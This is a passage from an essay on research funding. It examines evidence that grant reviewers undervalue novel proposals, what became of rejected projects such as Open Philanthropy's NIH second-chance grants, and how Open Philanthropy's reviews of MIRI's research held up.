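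The European Union created the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research, and the ERC's governing council reminds panels of that mission. A larger study, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), analysed 8,717 applications from the ERC's first seven years. Applicants were less likely to win grants if, in the previous five years, they had published at least one paper in the most novel 1% of their field, again judged by new combinations of cited journals. The same was true among applicants who had published some of the most cited papers in their field, so a lack of conventional success doesn't explain the difference.

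The final version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), reports that the disadvantage was greatest for researchers early in their careers and for those outside the top institutions. It also summarises a study of Japanese grants by Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), which found that competitive project funding was more likely to select novel ideas from senior researchers and men than from junior researchers and women. Panels may take a strange idea seriously when they already trust the person proposing it. If AI safety panels do the same, a grantmaker looking for undervalued proposals should start with the odd ones from unknown applicants.

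The Swiss and ERC studies both measured the novelty of applicants' past papers. Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals, so they could not tell whether an applicant with an unusual record had proposed something unusual this time. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), whose study Veugelers and colleagues summarise, analysed the proposals themselves. Among more than 18,000 applications to an Australian programme, they found that those combining more distant disciplines were less likely to win funding. Combining disciplines is only one kind of novelty, and it brings other problems, such as finding reviewers who understand every part.

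None of these researchers could compare the rejected projects with the funded ones after the work was done. In an article about the Swiss study, Ayoubi and Pezzoni say they have not shown whether the panels' decisions were justified. The Swiss foundation has nevertheless made its novelty requirement more explicit to applicants and reviewers. That may not be enough, since the ERC's panels had an explicit mission too. Veugelers and colleagues quote one ERC panel member who warned people not to be fooled by the slogan or "forget the feasibility aspects".

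Applicants may adapt to all this before they apply. Veugelers and colleagues found that some unsuccessful ERC applicants cut back on highly novel research, and cautiously suggest they had learned that funders do not reward it. If so, a funder will receive fewer unusual ideas than the field could supply, and it cannot recover the missing ones by changing how it scores proposals.

### Late recognition

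Data on published papers show one way panels could undervalue good novel work without disliking it. In *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked, for 14 years, about a million papers published in 2001. Only 11% cited a new combination of journals. The team gave these papers a higher novelty score the less related the newly combined journals were, and called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

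Highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. For moderately novel papers, this advantage took at least nine years to appear. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. A panel that judges applicants by recent citations and well-known journals will therefore underrate people whose best work is novel.

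The citations of highly novel papers were also 15% more spread out, and their odds of being among the 1% most cited papers were 40% higher. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching that group, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. For a grantmaker, this supports funding several novel projects and hoping that one does very well. It gives little reason to fund any one proposal that reviewers think will fail. The data also leave out projects that never produced a paper, which may be more common among novel ones.

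Many novel papers were read mainly in other fields and were no more likely than ordinary papers to become highly cited in their own. A safety proposal that uses ideas from economics or statistical physics might likewise look weak to alignment researchers but prove useful to others. Slow recognition may sometimes be a drawback, however. If a funder expects dangerous systems in three years, a result that other researchers start to use in year five may come too late, and a reviewer who gives the proposal a lower score for that reason is not penalizing novelty.

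### Evidence that reviewers like novelty

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined papers submitted to 49 journals, mostly in physics. Papers that cited unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted. Papers whose references were mostly conventional were also more likely to be accepted, which suggests that the best strategy was to add something new to mostly conventional work. Among papers with similar reviewer recommendations, editors still favoured the more novel ones. Teplitskiy also worked on the experiments with invented scores, so these findings do not come from a competing group of researchers.

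Journals and funders may differ partly because papers report finished work. Suppose 80 of 100 conventional projects work, and 20 of 100 novel ones do. If only the successes become papers, a journal receives 80 conventional papers and 20 novel ones, and its editors may reasonably prefer the novel ones. Grant reviewers have to judge all 200 projects before anyone knows which will work. They could give the novel ones lower scores on average without any bias, even if they would welcome the 20 successes as papers.

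Lane and colleagues add that reviewers of a paper can concentrate on finding faults because the authors have already set out its strengths. In a proposal, both the strengths and the faults are still uncertain. A reviewer who judges proposals the way they judge journal papers will search thoroughly for what could go wrong and spend too little time on what success would be worth.

Reviewers can also be too generous to new ideas. The AI experts studied by Si and by Wen often overrated untested or mathematically complex methods. Those studies are closer to a safety funder's work than research on hormone diseases is, although neither was designed to measure whether reviewers penalize novelty.

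Reviewers quite likely give the most novel proposals lower scores, but the evidence gives little indication of how much of the difference is undeserved. It doesn't justify adding points to every proposal described as new, because modest novelty seems to help applicants and the most novel proposals will include the most confused as well as the most original.

### Checks a grantmaker can run

The easiest precaution is to collect every reviewer's score and reasons before reviewers see each other's, and to keep them after the discussion. The grantmaker can then list the proposals whose scores fell most in the meeting and ask what changed. The lower score is right if a reviewer pointed out a fatal error in a proof, but if reviewers who had scored the proposal highly lowered their scores when nobody had raised a new objection, the original scores are probably the better guide.

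Comparing near and distant experts takes more care. For the new optimiser that the Alignment Project is funding, the near experts would be people who design training methods, and the distant ones might be physicists or researchers who test finished models. The near experts will probably score it lower, but they would probably score a conventional proposal lower too, so the gap might reveal a problem only if it is much larger than usual.

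A single proposal can seldom show this. In the medical experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points even after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If two specialists and two reviewers from more distant fields score a proposal, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.7 points between the two pairs' average scores, in either direction. A funder with 100 proposals reviewed this way could compare the average gap for the 20 most novel proposals with the average for the other 80, but a difference of less than about 0.9 points could still easily be chance. Even if the gap is larger for novel proposals, the specialists may be seeing real flaws that the other reviewers miss, so the funder still has to read their reasons.

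Reviewers should also mark novelty, feasibility and value separately, and then give an overall score. AISI's criteria already separate innovation from feasibility. The grantmaker can then compare proposals with the same marks for feasibility and value to see whether the more novel ones get lower overall scores. Suppose ordinary proposals with middling marks on both average 6 overall, and highly novel ones with the same marks average 5. Reviewers are then taking off a point for something they have not recorded as a doubt about feasibility or value. Even if there is no difference, there could still be a penalty for novelty, because a reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar method may give the proposal a low mark for feasibility.

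Reviewers from different fields will find different things new, so their own novelty marks are an imperfect measure here. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving evaluators an objective measure of each proposal's novelty. AI safety has no equivalent of the medical index, but a funder could ask someone outside the panel to search for the closest earlier work and describe what the proposal changes.

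Funders who use a language model to screen applications can test it more directly than they can test people. They can take a few hundred proposals and give the model two versions of each, one presented as an extension of established work and the other as a break with it. The plan is the same in both versions, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the presentation. This would show whether describing a proposal as novel changes its score, but not whether the model misjudges unfamiliar methods however applicants describe them.

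Only results can show that the scores were too low. A funder can compare novel and conventional projects that it funded at similar scores, and see which met more of their goals or produced more useful work. If the novel ones do clearly better, reviewers have probably been underrating them. The comparison is fair only if the funder chose both groups in the same way. If it funds low-scoring novel proposals only after a long investigation, but conventional ones straight from the ranking, the novel projects may do better because of the investigation. Judging the projects after two years would also favour the conventional ones if novel safety research takes as long to be recognised as the novel papers from 2001 did.

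## What became of proposals that were turned down

Some rejected ideas later succeed. To decide how often to overrule its reviewers, a funder needs to know what share of rejected proposals would have succeeded and how much it would have cost to fund them all. That share is a hit rate, which is the proportion of a stated group of proposals that succeed by a stated measure.

### Famous rejections

In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly applied for grants to make a medicine from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Funders turned her down, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change stopped the molecule from provoking inflammation. The main covid-19 vaccines relied on that change, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

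Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, have a similar history. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain basic patterns, and many researchers and funders lost interest. A few people kept working on them, and in 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

People retell these cases because the ideas worked. They don't retell the cases of applicants whose equally odd ideas went nowhere, so the stories give no hit rate. Suppose that one of a group of rejected proposals would have been a great success, and that each would have cost £450,000, roughly the Alignment Project's average grant:

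| Similar proposals rejected | Great successes | Hit rate | Cost of funding them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | £9 million |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | £90 million |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | £900 million |

The famous story would be the same in all three cases. The covid vaccines would have been a bargain even at £900 million, but a funder that can afford 60 grants and cannot tell the 2,000 proposals apart has a 3% chance of funding the right one.

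The effect the missing grants would have had is also unclear. Karikó succeeded without them. The inflammation was a real obstacle until 2005, so a reviewer who doubted the method in 1992 may have been right about it as it then stood. Neural networks in the 1970s lacked the data and computing power that later made them work. More money might have brought either success forward by years, or it might have run out before these obstacles were overcome.

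### Open Philanthropy's second-chance programme

Open Philanthropy once looked for good projects among proposals the NIH had rejected. The NIH had set up its Transformative Research Award in 2009 for unconventional, high-risk projects. It received 150 to 300 proposals a year and funded 8 to 12, turning down some that its own reviewers considered worthy. *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs 2017) describes how the NIH agreed to email everyone it had turned down in 2016 and invite them to send Open Philanthropy the same proposal, along with the NIH reviewers' comments. More than half of that year's applicants did so, and Open Philanthropy had 120 proposals within three weeks.

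Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes the selection. A core team of four read all 120 abstracts, discussed them for about nine hours and kept 73. One or two reviewers then spent three to four hours on each, and the team met for another 18 hours. Staff took about 20 proposals to the foundation's decision-makers, sought outside reviews for some of them, and funded four, for $10.8 million in total. The written evaluations alone must have taken between 330 and 580 hours. The process lasted about 360 days from launch to the last approval.

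Open Philanthropy's staff found very little correlation between their judgments and the NIH's. At the NIH, a board of 12 to 15 scientists had read every application and passed some to subject experts. Of the 73 proposals that survived Open Philanthropy's first stage, 44% had also survived the board's first cut, as had 40% of the final 15.

This is weaker evidence that review is arbitrary than it looks, because the 120 proposals did not include the NIH's winners, on which the two groups were most likely to agree. Open Philanthropy later had its team score the public abstracts of the 12 winners. They averaged 3.6 out of 5, and all 12 would have passed the first stage, compared with 61% of the rejected proposals. If the team had rated winners no higher than rejected proposals, the chance of all 12 passing would have been about 0.3%. The foundation calls this scoring blind but doesn't mention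 mixing the winners with rejected abstracts, so staff may have known they were scoring winners and been generous. The two groups also used different criteria, since Open Philanthropy was looking for the largest humanitarian benefit and the NIH for work that might overturn a field's basic ideas. A proposal could therefore do well with one group and badly with the other without either misjudging whether it would work.

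The team was surprised to find that many of the proposals were no more novel than those that ordinary calls attract. Youngs suggests that applicants feel they must keep within limits to get past a panel. That fits the behaviour of the unsuccessful European applicants who cut back on highly novel research. A funder who collects another funder's rejections may therefore find few strange ideas among them, even when the original programme asked for strange ideas.

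For a grantmaker interested in implausible proposals, the programme is only a partial test, because some of the 120 were rejected for lack of money rather than disbelief. But the NIH board had rejected nine of the final 15 in its first cut, before any subject expert commented on them. A second team with different aims would probably find proposals it liked among AISI's first-stage rejections too. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that they had also missed deserving projects, though they disagreed about which ones.

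### The dog vaccine

The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to Stephen Johnston of Arizona State University for a trial of a vaccine to prevent cancer in dogs. Tumour cells make mistakes in processing RNA and so produce abnormal protein fragments, some of which many cancers share. Johnston's vaccine contains 31 of these fragments, in the hope that the immune system will learn to recognise them and destroy cancerous cells before a tumour forms.

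Of the four projects, this is the one experts came closest to finding implausible. Johnston told dvm360, for *Striving to end canine cancer with vaccinations* (2023), that the work began partly as a challenge, "because everybody said we couldn't do it", and that no specialists in human cancer would collaborate. Open Philanthropy's staff called it the notable exception among otherwise conventional proposals. They thought other funders were unlikely to pay for it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arizona State University — Canine Cancer Vaccine Clinical Trial (Stephen Johnston)*, and the grant later grew to $7.4 million.

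The trial began in May 2019. Vets at three universities randomly assigned about 800 healthy pet dogs to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and examined them every six months. Neither the owners nor the vets knew which dogs had received the vaccine. The trial mainly tested whether vaccinated dogs would develop fewer malignant tumours. Johnston said at the start that the answer might begin to show within two years.

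The trial ended on 4 May 2024. A month later Calviri (2024), the company Johnston co-founded to develop the vaccine, announced that it was still analysing the effect on cancer and would publish the result in a peer-reviewed journal. It also called the results encouraging and said it had begun producing an improved version for sale. As of December 2026, no result on cancer incidence appears to have been published. One paper from the trial, *Low prevalence of occult cancer diagnosis* (2024), reports that vets found cancer in 24 of the 902 dogs they screened for entry, but it doesn't cover the vaccine's effect. By October 2025 Calviri was concentrating on launching a blood test for cancer in dogs, according to Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Calviri Taking the Next Steps to Help a Man's Best Friend* (2025).

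Calviri did release interim figures in 2023, which dvm360 reported as 85 tumours in the control group and 30 in the vaccine group. Each group had about 400 dogs, but Calviri had left out the roughly 35% of vaccinated dogs that showed no immune response, so it was comparing 400 controls with some 260 vaccinated dogs. If the vaccine did nothing and those 260 were otherwise typical, they would have had about 55 tumours, 30 fewer than the controls. The smaller number of dogs therefore accounts for about 30 of the 55 fewer tumours reported in the vaccine group.

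The vaccine could explain the other 25, but so could the tendency of younger and healthier dogs both to respond well to vaccines and to get less cancer. The number of tumours among the 140 or so excluded dogs would help to settle this. About 30, the same rate as in the controls, would suggest that the vaccine protected the dogs that responded to it, while about 55 would mean that the vaccinated dogs as a whole did no better than the controls.

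Even the full result may not settle whether the idea works. Open Philanthropy warned in 2017 that the trial was "somewhat underpowered", meaning too small to reliably detect an effect of the likely size. If a fifth of unvaccinated dogs develop tumours, a trial with 400 dogs in each group has only about a one in three chance of detecting a 20% reduction. A vaccine that effective would be valuable, but it would probably be judged a failure in this trial.

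### The other three grants

Gregory Timp of the University of Notre Dame received $2.1 million for an instrument to read the sequence of amino acids in a single protein. The instrument pulls the protein through a hole about the width of one amino acid and measures how much electric current the protein blocks. Open Philanthropy later added $1.8 million over two years, so its staff evidently liked the progress.

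In *Calling the amino acid sequence of a protein/peptide from the nanospectrum*, Liu, Dong and Timp (2022) used the technique to measure two synthetic chains of 42 amino acids, one a scrambled version of the other. They averaged the signals from hundreds of molecules and compared them with the signals predicted from the known sequences. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.90. Predictions for random sequences also correlated highly, averaging 0.84 and 0.80, because the matching procedure stretches and squeezes each prediction to fit. The team estimated that only about 2 in 10,000 random sequences would match the first signal as closely as the correct one did, and 22 in 10,000 the second.

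So the instrument could confirm a sequence the researchers already knew. Reading an unknown protein is much harder, and Liu and colleagues still called interpreting the signals "a daunting challenge". A more recent review, *Following the central dogma*, treats the group's earlier work as a proof of concept and notes doubts about whether the method could distinguish all the amino acids.

The $1.5 million grant to Alexander Tarakhovsky's laboratory at Rockefeller University has the clearest scientific result. The team wanted to study how the yellow fever virus imitates histones, the proteins around which cells wind their DNA, and whether other viruses do the same. Mourão, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A histone-like motif in yellow fever virus contributes to viral replication*, showed that part of the virus's shell protein resembles a histone closely enough to attach to BRD4, a human protein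 that helps switch genes on. When they altered the two amino acids responsible, the virus spread less well in human and mosquito cells. Some of the altered viruses then mutated back, which suggests that the virus benefits from the imitation.

*Viral Hijacking of BET Proteins*, a later review, describes a similar imitation in the virus that causes covid-19. A treatment is still a long way off. Mourão and colleagues found that a drug acting on BRD4 and its relatives made the yellow fever virus multiply faster, so a useful drug would have to act on the viral protein instead. Not all the credit belongs to the grant, since the laboratory had already discovered the mechanism when it applied.

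The smallest grant, $825,000, went to Tammy Chang at the University of California, San Francisco. Chang planned to clear damaged cells out of a liver while leaving its structure in place, so that stem cells could grow into it. The project's outcome is unclear.

The programme's hit rate depends on what counts as success. The yellow fever project produced a published finding that supports its main idea, and the protein reader arguably did too. None of the first three projects appears to have produced a treatment or an instrument in general use within nine years. Counting only the yellow fever project, one grant in four succeeded, at a cost of $10.8 million, or $13.6 million with the later additions. But with only four grants, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

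This is also not the hit rate of rejected proposals in general, because Open Philanthropy picked these four from 120 after hundreds of hours of work. Some of the other 116 may have gone ahead with money from elsewhere. Finding the hit rate of the whole group would require tracing every proposal in it.

### Applicants who narrowly missed

Larger studies have followed scientists whose applications fell just below the funding line. They resemble the applicants just above it, so comparing the two groups gives a fair idea of what the grant itself changed.

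Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000 and measured success by publications and citations. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Their explanation is that scientists whom the NIH turns down usually find money elsewhere.

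If so, turning down a good applicant does less harm than it seems, because much of the work happens anyway. This is less reassuring in AI safety, where applicants have fewer other places to seek funding. The study also followed people instead of projects, so if a scientist drops a rejected idea and publishes just as many papers on something less risky, its figures will not show that the idea was lost.

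*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss applicants' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. But a near miss also increased a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points.

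The departures could explain the better record of those who stayed, if mainly weaker scientists left. The researchers tested this by removing the weakest narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share, and the near-miss group still did better. They conclude that the setback itself may have improved the people who persevered. The figures don't show what the scientists who left would have discovered, so funders should not take comfort from them. They also don't establish that the reviewers chose the wrong projects, since a near-miss applicant's later hits may have had nothing to do with the rejected proposal.

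In the third study, *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 finished manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. They judged the success of the 808 that were eventually published by how often other papers cited them. On average the journals judged well. Manuscripts with worse review scores were cited less, and those that editors rejected without review were cited less than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

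The journals accepted only about 60 of the manuscripts. If they had drawn 60 of the 808 published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 of the most cited about a third of the time. Their rejection of all 14 is often told as a scandal, and it is a poor result for journals that aim to pick the best, since they did no better than chance with the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that editors are biased against outstanding work. Citations also depend partly on where a paper appears, so the journals' prestige may explain some of the gap between accepted and rejected papers. This makes it more striking that the 14 did so well without that prestige.

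### Far below the funding line

None of this is much evidence about implausible proposals, most of which rank far below the funding line. An NIH application that narrowly misses funding has usually impressed several reviewers, and the agency would have funded it with a slightly larger budget. Researchers study near misses because they closely resemble funded proposals, so the results don't extend to proposals that most reviewers thought hopeless.

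The manuscripts rejected without review are a closer comparison to implausible proposals. They did worse on average but included most of the greatest successes. However, editors often reject a paper because it seems too narrow or dull for their readers, and only sometimes because they think it is wrong. The manuscripts also reported finished work, whereas an implausible proposal may fail before there is anything to publish.

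A large group of rejected proposals can include many good projects even if only a small share are good. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals and about 700 at the first stage. Suppose 20% of the 41 would have been worth funding, but only 2% of the 700. AISI would then have missed about 8 good projects near the funding cutoff and 14 far below it. At £450,000 each, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million, or £2.3 million for each good project. Funding all 700 would cost £315 million, or £22.5 million for each good project. In this example, most of the good projects AISI missed are far below the cutoff, but funding them would cost about ten times as much per good project unless someone found a way to tell them from the rest.

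The two percentages are invented, and AI safety funders' published records of their rounds do not include real ones. AISI announced the 60 grants too early to report what the rejected applicants did next, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of near misses does not include results either.

Another funder could repeat the second-chance programme in AI safety with fairly little effort, since AISI's first-stage applications are short and the NIH did little more than send an email in 2016. But to learn about implausible proposals, the second funder would have to fund some that the first reviewers had ranked lowest, and track the ones it also turned down.

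## Finding out what the reviewers' objection rests on

All proposals far below the funding line have bad scores, so the scores won't help a funder much in finding the good projects among them. The reviewers' reasons might help. One proposal may have scored badly because it contains a fatal error, and another because the reviewers had never seen the method before.

To find out what an objection rests on, a grantmaker can get it in writing, classify it, let the applicant answer, ask a reviewer from another field, and learn what evidence would change the sceptics' minds. Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure, but Open Philanthropy took most of these steps when it considered grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Both organisations published enough to show what the objections were and how well they held up over the next ten years.

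The procedure is too slow to use on every application. Spending two hours on each of the Alignment Project's 700 or so first-stage rejections would take about 1,400 hours. The procedure makes most sense when something suggests that a low score may be wrong, for example when reviewers gave incompatible reasons for it.

### Sorting the objections

The grantmaker should ask each reviewer for the main reason the project would fail and the percentage chance that it will succeed anyway. People use "unlikely" for anything from 1% to 30%. To justify the same grant, a project with a 1% chance of success has to be worth 30 times as much if it succeeds as one with a 30% chance.

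Most written objections will fit one of five descriptions:

| Objection | How to check it | Should it end the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal contradicts a known result | Another expert checks whether the result applies | Yes, if it applies and the applicant cannot change the plan |
| Success would not reduce the risk | The applicant sets out each step from the result to lower risk | Only if the grantmaker finds no credible route |
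| The method is unfamiliar | The reviewer summarises the proposal and the applicant corrects the summary | No |
| The team cannot do the work | The grantmaker looks at past work and asks who could fill the gaps | No, unless nobody suitable would do it |
| The project could do harm | A specialist examines how the harm would happen | Yes, if safeguards would leave the likely harm greater than the likely benefit |

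A reviewer who cites a known result against a proposal should show that the proposal meets the result's conditions. Minsky and Papert's proof, for example, did not apply to the more complex neural networks that later succeeded.

Doubts about whether a project's success would reduce risk are harder to check, because that depends on what future AI systems will be like. Experts in the project's method have no special authority on this question. Someone who designs optimisers can judge whether a new one will train a large model, but may know little about whether using it would make the model safer.

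Reviewers seldom admit that a method is unfamiliar to them. They are more likely to call the proposal unclear or poorly motivated, so it helps to have them summarize it in their own words. If the applicant has to correct the summary on an important point, the reviewer's score was based on a misunderstanding of the proposal.

The grantmaker should not average a warning about harm with the other reviewers' scores, since a better chance of success makes the harm more likely.

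The grantmaker should ask the reviewer from another field whether the objection depends on an assumption that only the first reviewers' field makes. If this reviewer scores the proposal higher, that is only weak evidence for it, because evaluators in the medical experiment gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. One such reviewer is enough, because a grantmaker who keeps asking until somebody is enthusiastic will find a supporter for almost any proposal.

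Finally, each sceptical reviewer should name a result that would raise their estimate, and say by how much. If a cheap experiment could produce that result, a pilot grant may be the best response. A reviewer who can't name one may be expressing a preference, or may have a reasonable doubt about systems that nobody can test yet.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2013 MIRI began to focus on a research programme it called agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. By 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and wanted to grow. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers.

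MIRI submitted five recent papers or results that it considered noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) review each of four papers. It also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result was still confidential, so only Christiano and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and the staff and advisors then met for a day.

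Open Philanthropy asked separately how much progress MIRI had made and how relevant its work was to reducing risk. On progress, the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written.

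The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks).

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but still gave it $500,000. It was unsure of its verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also expected MIRI to bring more people and more varied approaches into the field, and thought a new machine-learning programme there might turn out better. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem years before most others, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed MIRI's staff something for the large amount of time they had spent on the review.

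Christiano's optimism was the opposite of the pattern in the medical experiment. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the other advisors, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, so his optimism could have come from sharing its assumptions.

### Where the disagreement lay

MIRI's director, Nate Soares, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), dealing with several technical objections in a few lines each. One outside reviewer had found gaps in a proof and thought considerable effort might repair it. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications of the disputed steps. Another objection was that the paper had ignored a simple standard forecasting method. Soares pointed to an example in the paper designed to show that such methods fail. Another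 expert could check both answers without taking a view on MIRI's programme as a whole.

The objections about relevance were different. One advisor expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb, not proofs, and so doubted that puzzles about proof would matter. Soares agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people would not deeply understand how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. But Soares was more pessimistic about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Reviews of five mathematical papers could hardly settle either disagreement.

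Dewey (2017) later put numbers on these doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, giving about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI. Partly because few AI researchers supported the work, Dewey lowered the chance that it would help significantly to about 20%, assuming the theory matured and others did little alignment research. Dewey was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. The final estimate was about a 10% chance that MIRI's theory would be very helpful. It would have been lower, but MIRI's researchers were optimistic and Dewey respected their record.

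Dewey also considered whether the reviewers disliked the work only because it was unfamiliar, and gave two reasons to doubt this. Reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values, so they were not dismissing everything from MIRI. When an applicant has put forward several ideas, a grantmaker can likewise check whether experts have taken up some of the others.

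An example of this kind of theory explaining or fixing a problem in a real AI system was most likely to change Dewey's mind. Dewey would also have thought better of MIRI's approach if learning from people had run into serious trouble. But much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the AI of 2017, and Dewey did not know how to gather much evidence about that case.

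### A prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI what to expect. Soares put each of four papers' chances of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers between 8% and 25%. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted more broadly that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

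If this is true, bad reviews are almost no evidence about progress. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that a group has made real progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time if the group had made progress and 95% of the time if it hadn't. After bad reviews, the chance is still about 9.5%. The 70% accurate reviewer in the earlier example would have lowered it to 4.5%. So a funder that accepts the claim should largely ignore the bad reviews but not raise its estimate, because a group with nothing to show could make the same prediction.

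The claim becomes useful when the applicant says who would be impressed, and after what preparation. Soares did some of this. Two of the papers mattered mainly in combination, and Soares put a 70% chance on Christiano seeing the pair as real progress and expected the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar calibre, to be at least a little excited by seeing both. A funder can arrange such a test and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. If the applicant cannot describe any reviewer who could tell good work from bad, the funder should decide on other grounds, such as the applicant's record.

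The self-reference paper was the one clear success, although Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict. If we treat each paper as receiving one independent verdict, the four forecasts imply about an even chance of at least one "good", so this result is consistent with them. It also suggests that an outside reviewer could recognise strong technical work from MIRI without long discussions, which makes the poor opinions of the other papers more informative. Soares agreed that neither of the two companion papers was particularly compelling on its own.

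MIRI's claim also doesn't fully explain Dewey's doubts, since Dewey had studied the work for 100 hours and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Some of that time was wasted, though. A MIRI staff member later admitted that many misunderstandings were discovered only when Dewey wrote a summary midway through. It would have been better to ask for that summary in the first week.

### One very positive review

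Combining the two companion papers led to a method called logical induction. Suppose nobody has computed the trillion-trillionth digit of pi. The digit is already fixed, so the usual rules of probability require a probability of 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest, which doesn't help someone who can't calculate it. One paper showed how to respect logical connections, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true add up to no more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, so that someone who had seen many digits of pi would think a 3 and a 5 equally likely for a much later digit. The simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible. Logical induction did both, though as a theory of ideal reasoning and not as a practical program.

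In 2017 a machine-learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work very favourably. Open Philanthropy describes the reviewer as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. It had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. It was still sceptical on balance, given its technical advisors' opinions and arguments, but now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

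Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a grant like MIRI's because of one review alone, so it was not following a champion rule, under which one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get a proposal funded. It already valued MIRI's people and unusual perspective. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

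The review answered the objection about technical quality better than the one about relevance. It had some bearing on relevance, because Dewey had counted the lack of strong supporters as evidence that the theory would not apply to real systems. But a mathematician can admire a theorem without expecting anyone to use it, so the grantmaker should have asked the enthusiast the same question as the sceptics, namely how likely the work was to reduce the risk and by what route. Open Philanthropy's short account of the grant includes no such estimate.

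Almost any project could pass a test that requires only a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value. If the chance of success were 0.1%, success would have to be worth $3.75 billion to justify a $3.75 million grant, and a funder trying to prevent a global catastrophe might accept that valuation. The grantmaker therefore also has to compare the project with others the same money could support.

The later grants relied less on new technical evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes the next one, $2,652,500 over two years. The foundation's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. The foundation gave another $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. In 2016 it had expected to stop within two or three years unless it saw a stronger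 case for the research.

### How the objections held up

Much of this money probably paid for research that the reviewers had never seen. In 2017 MIRI began a new, mostly unpublished programme to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with the usual machine learning methods. The programme became MIRI's largest. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He was not referring to agent foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale. If a funder offers general support because of one piece of work, it should ask how much of the money will go to that work.

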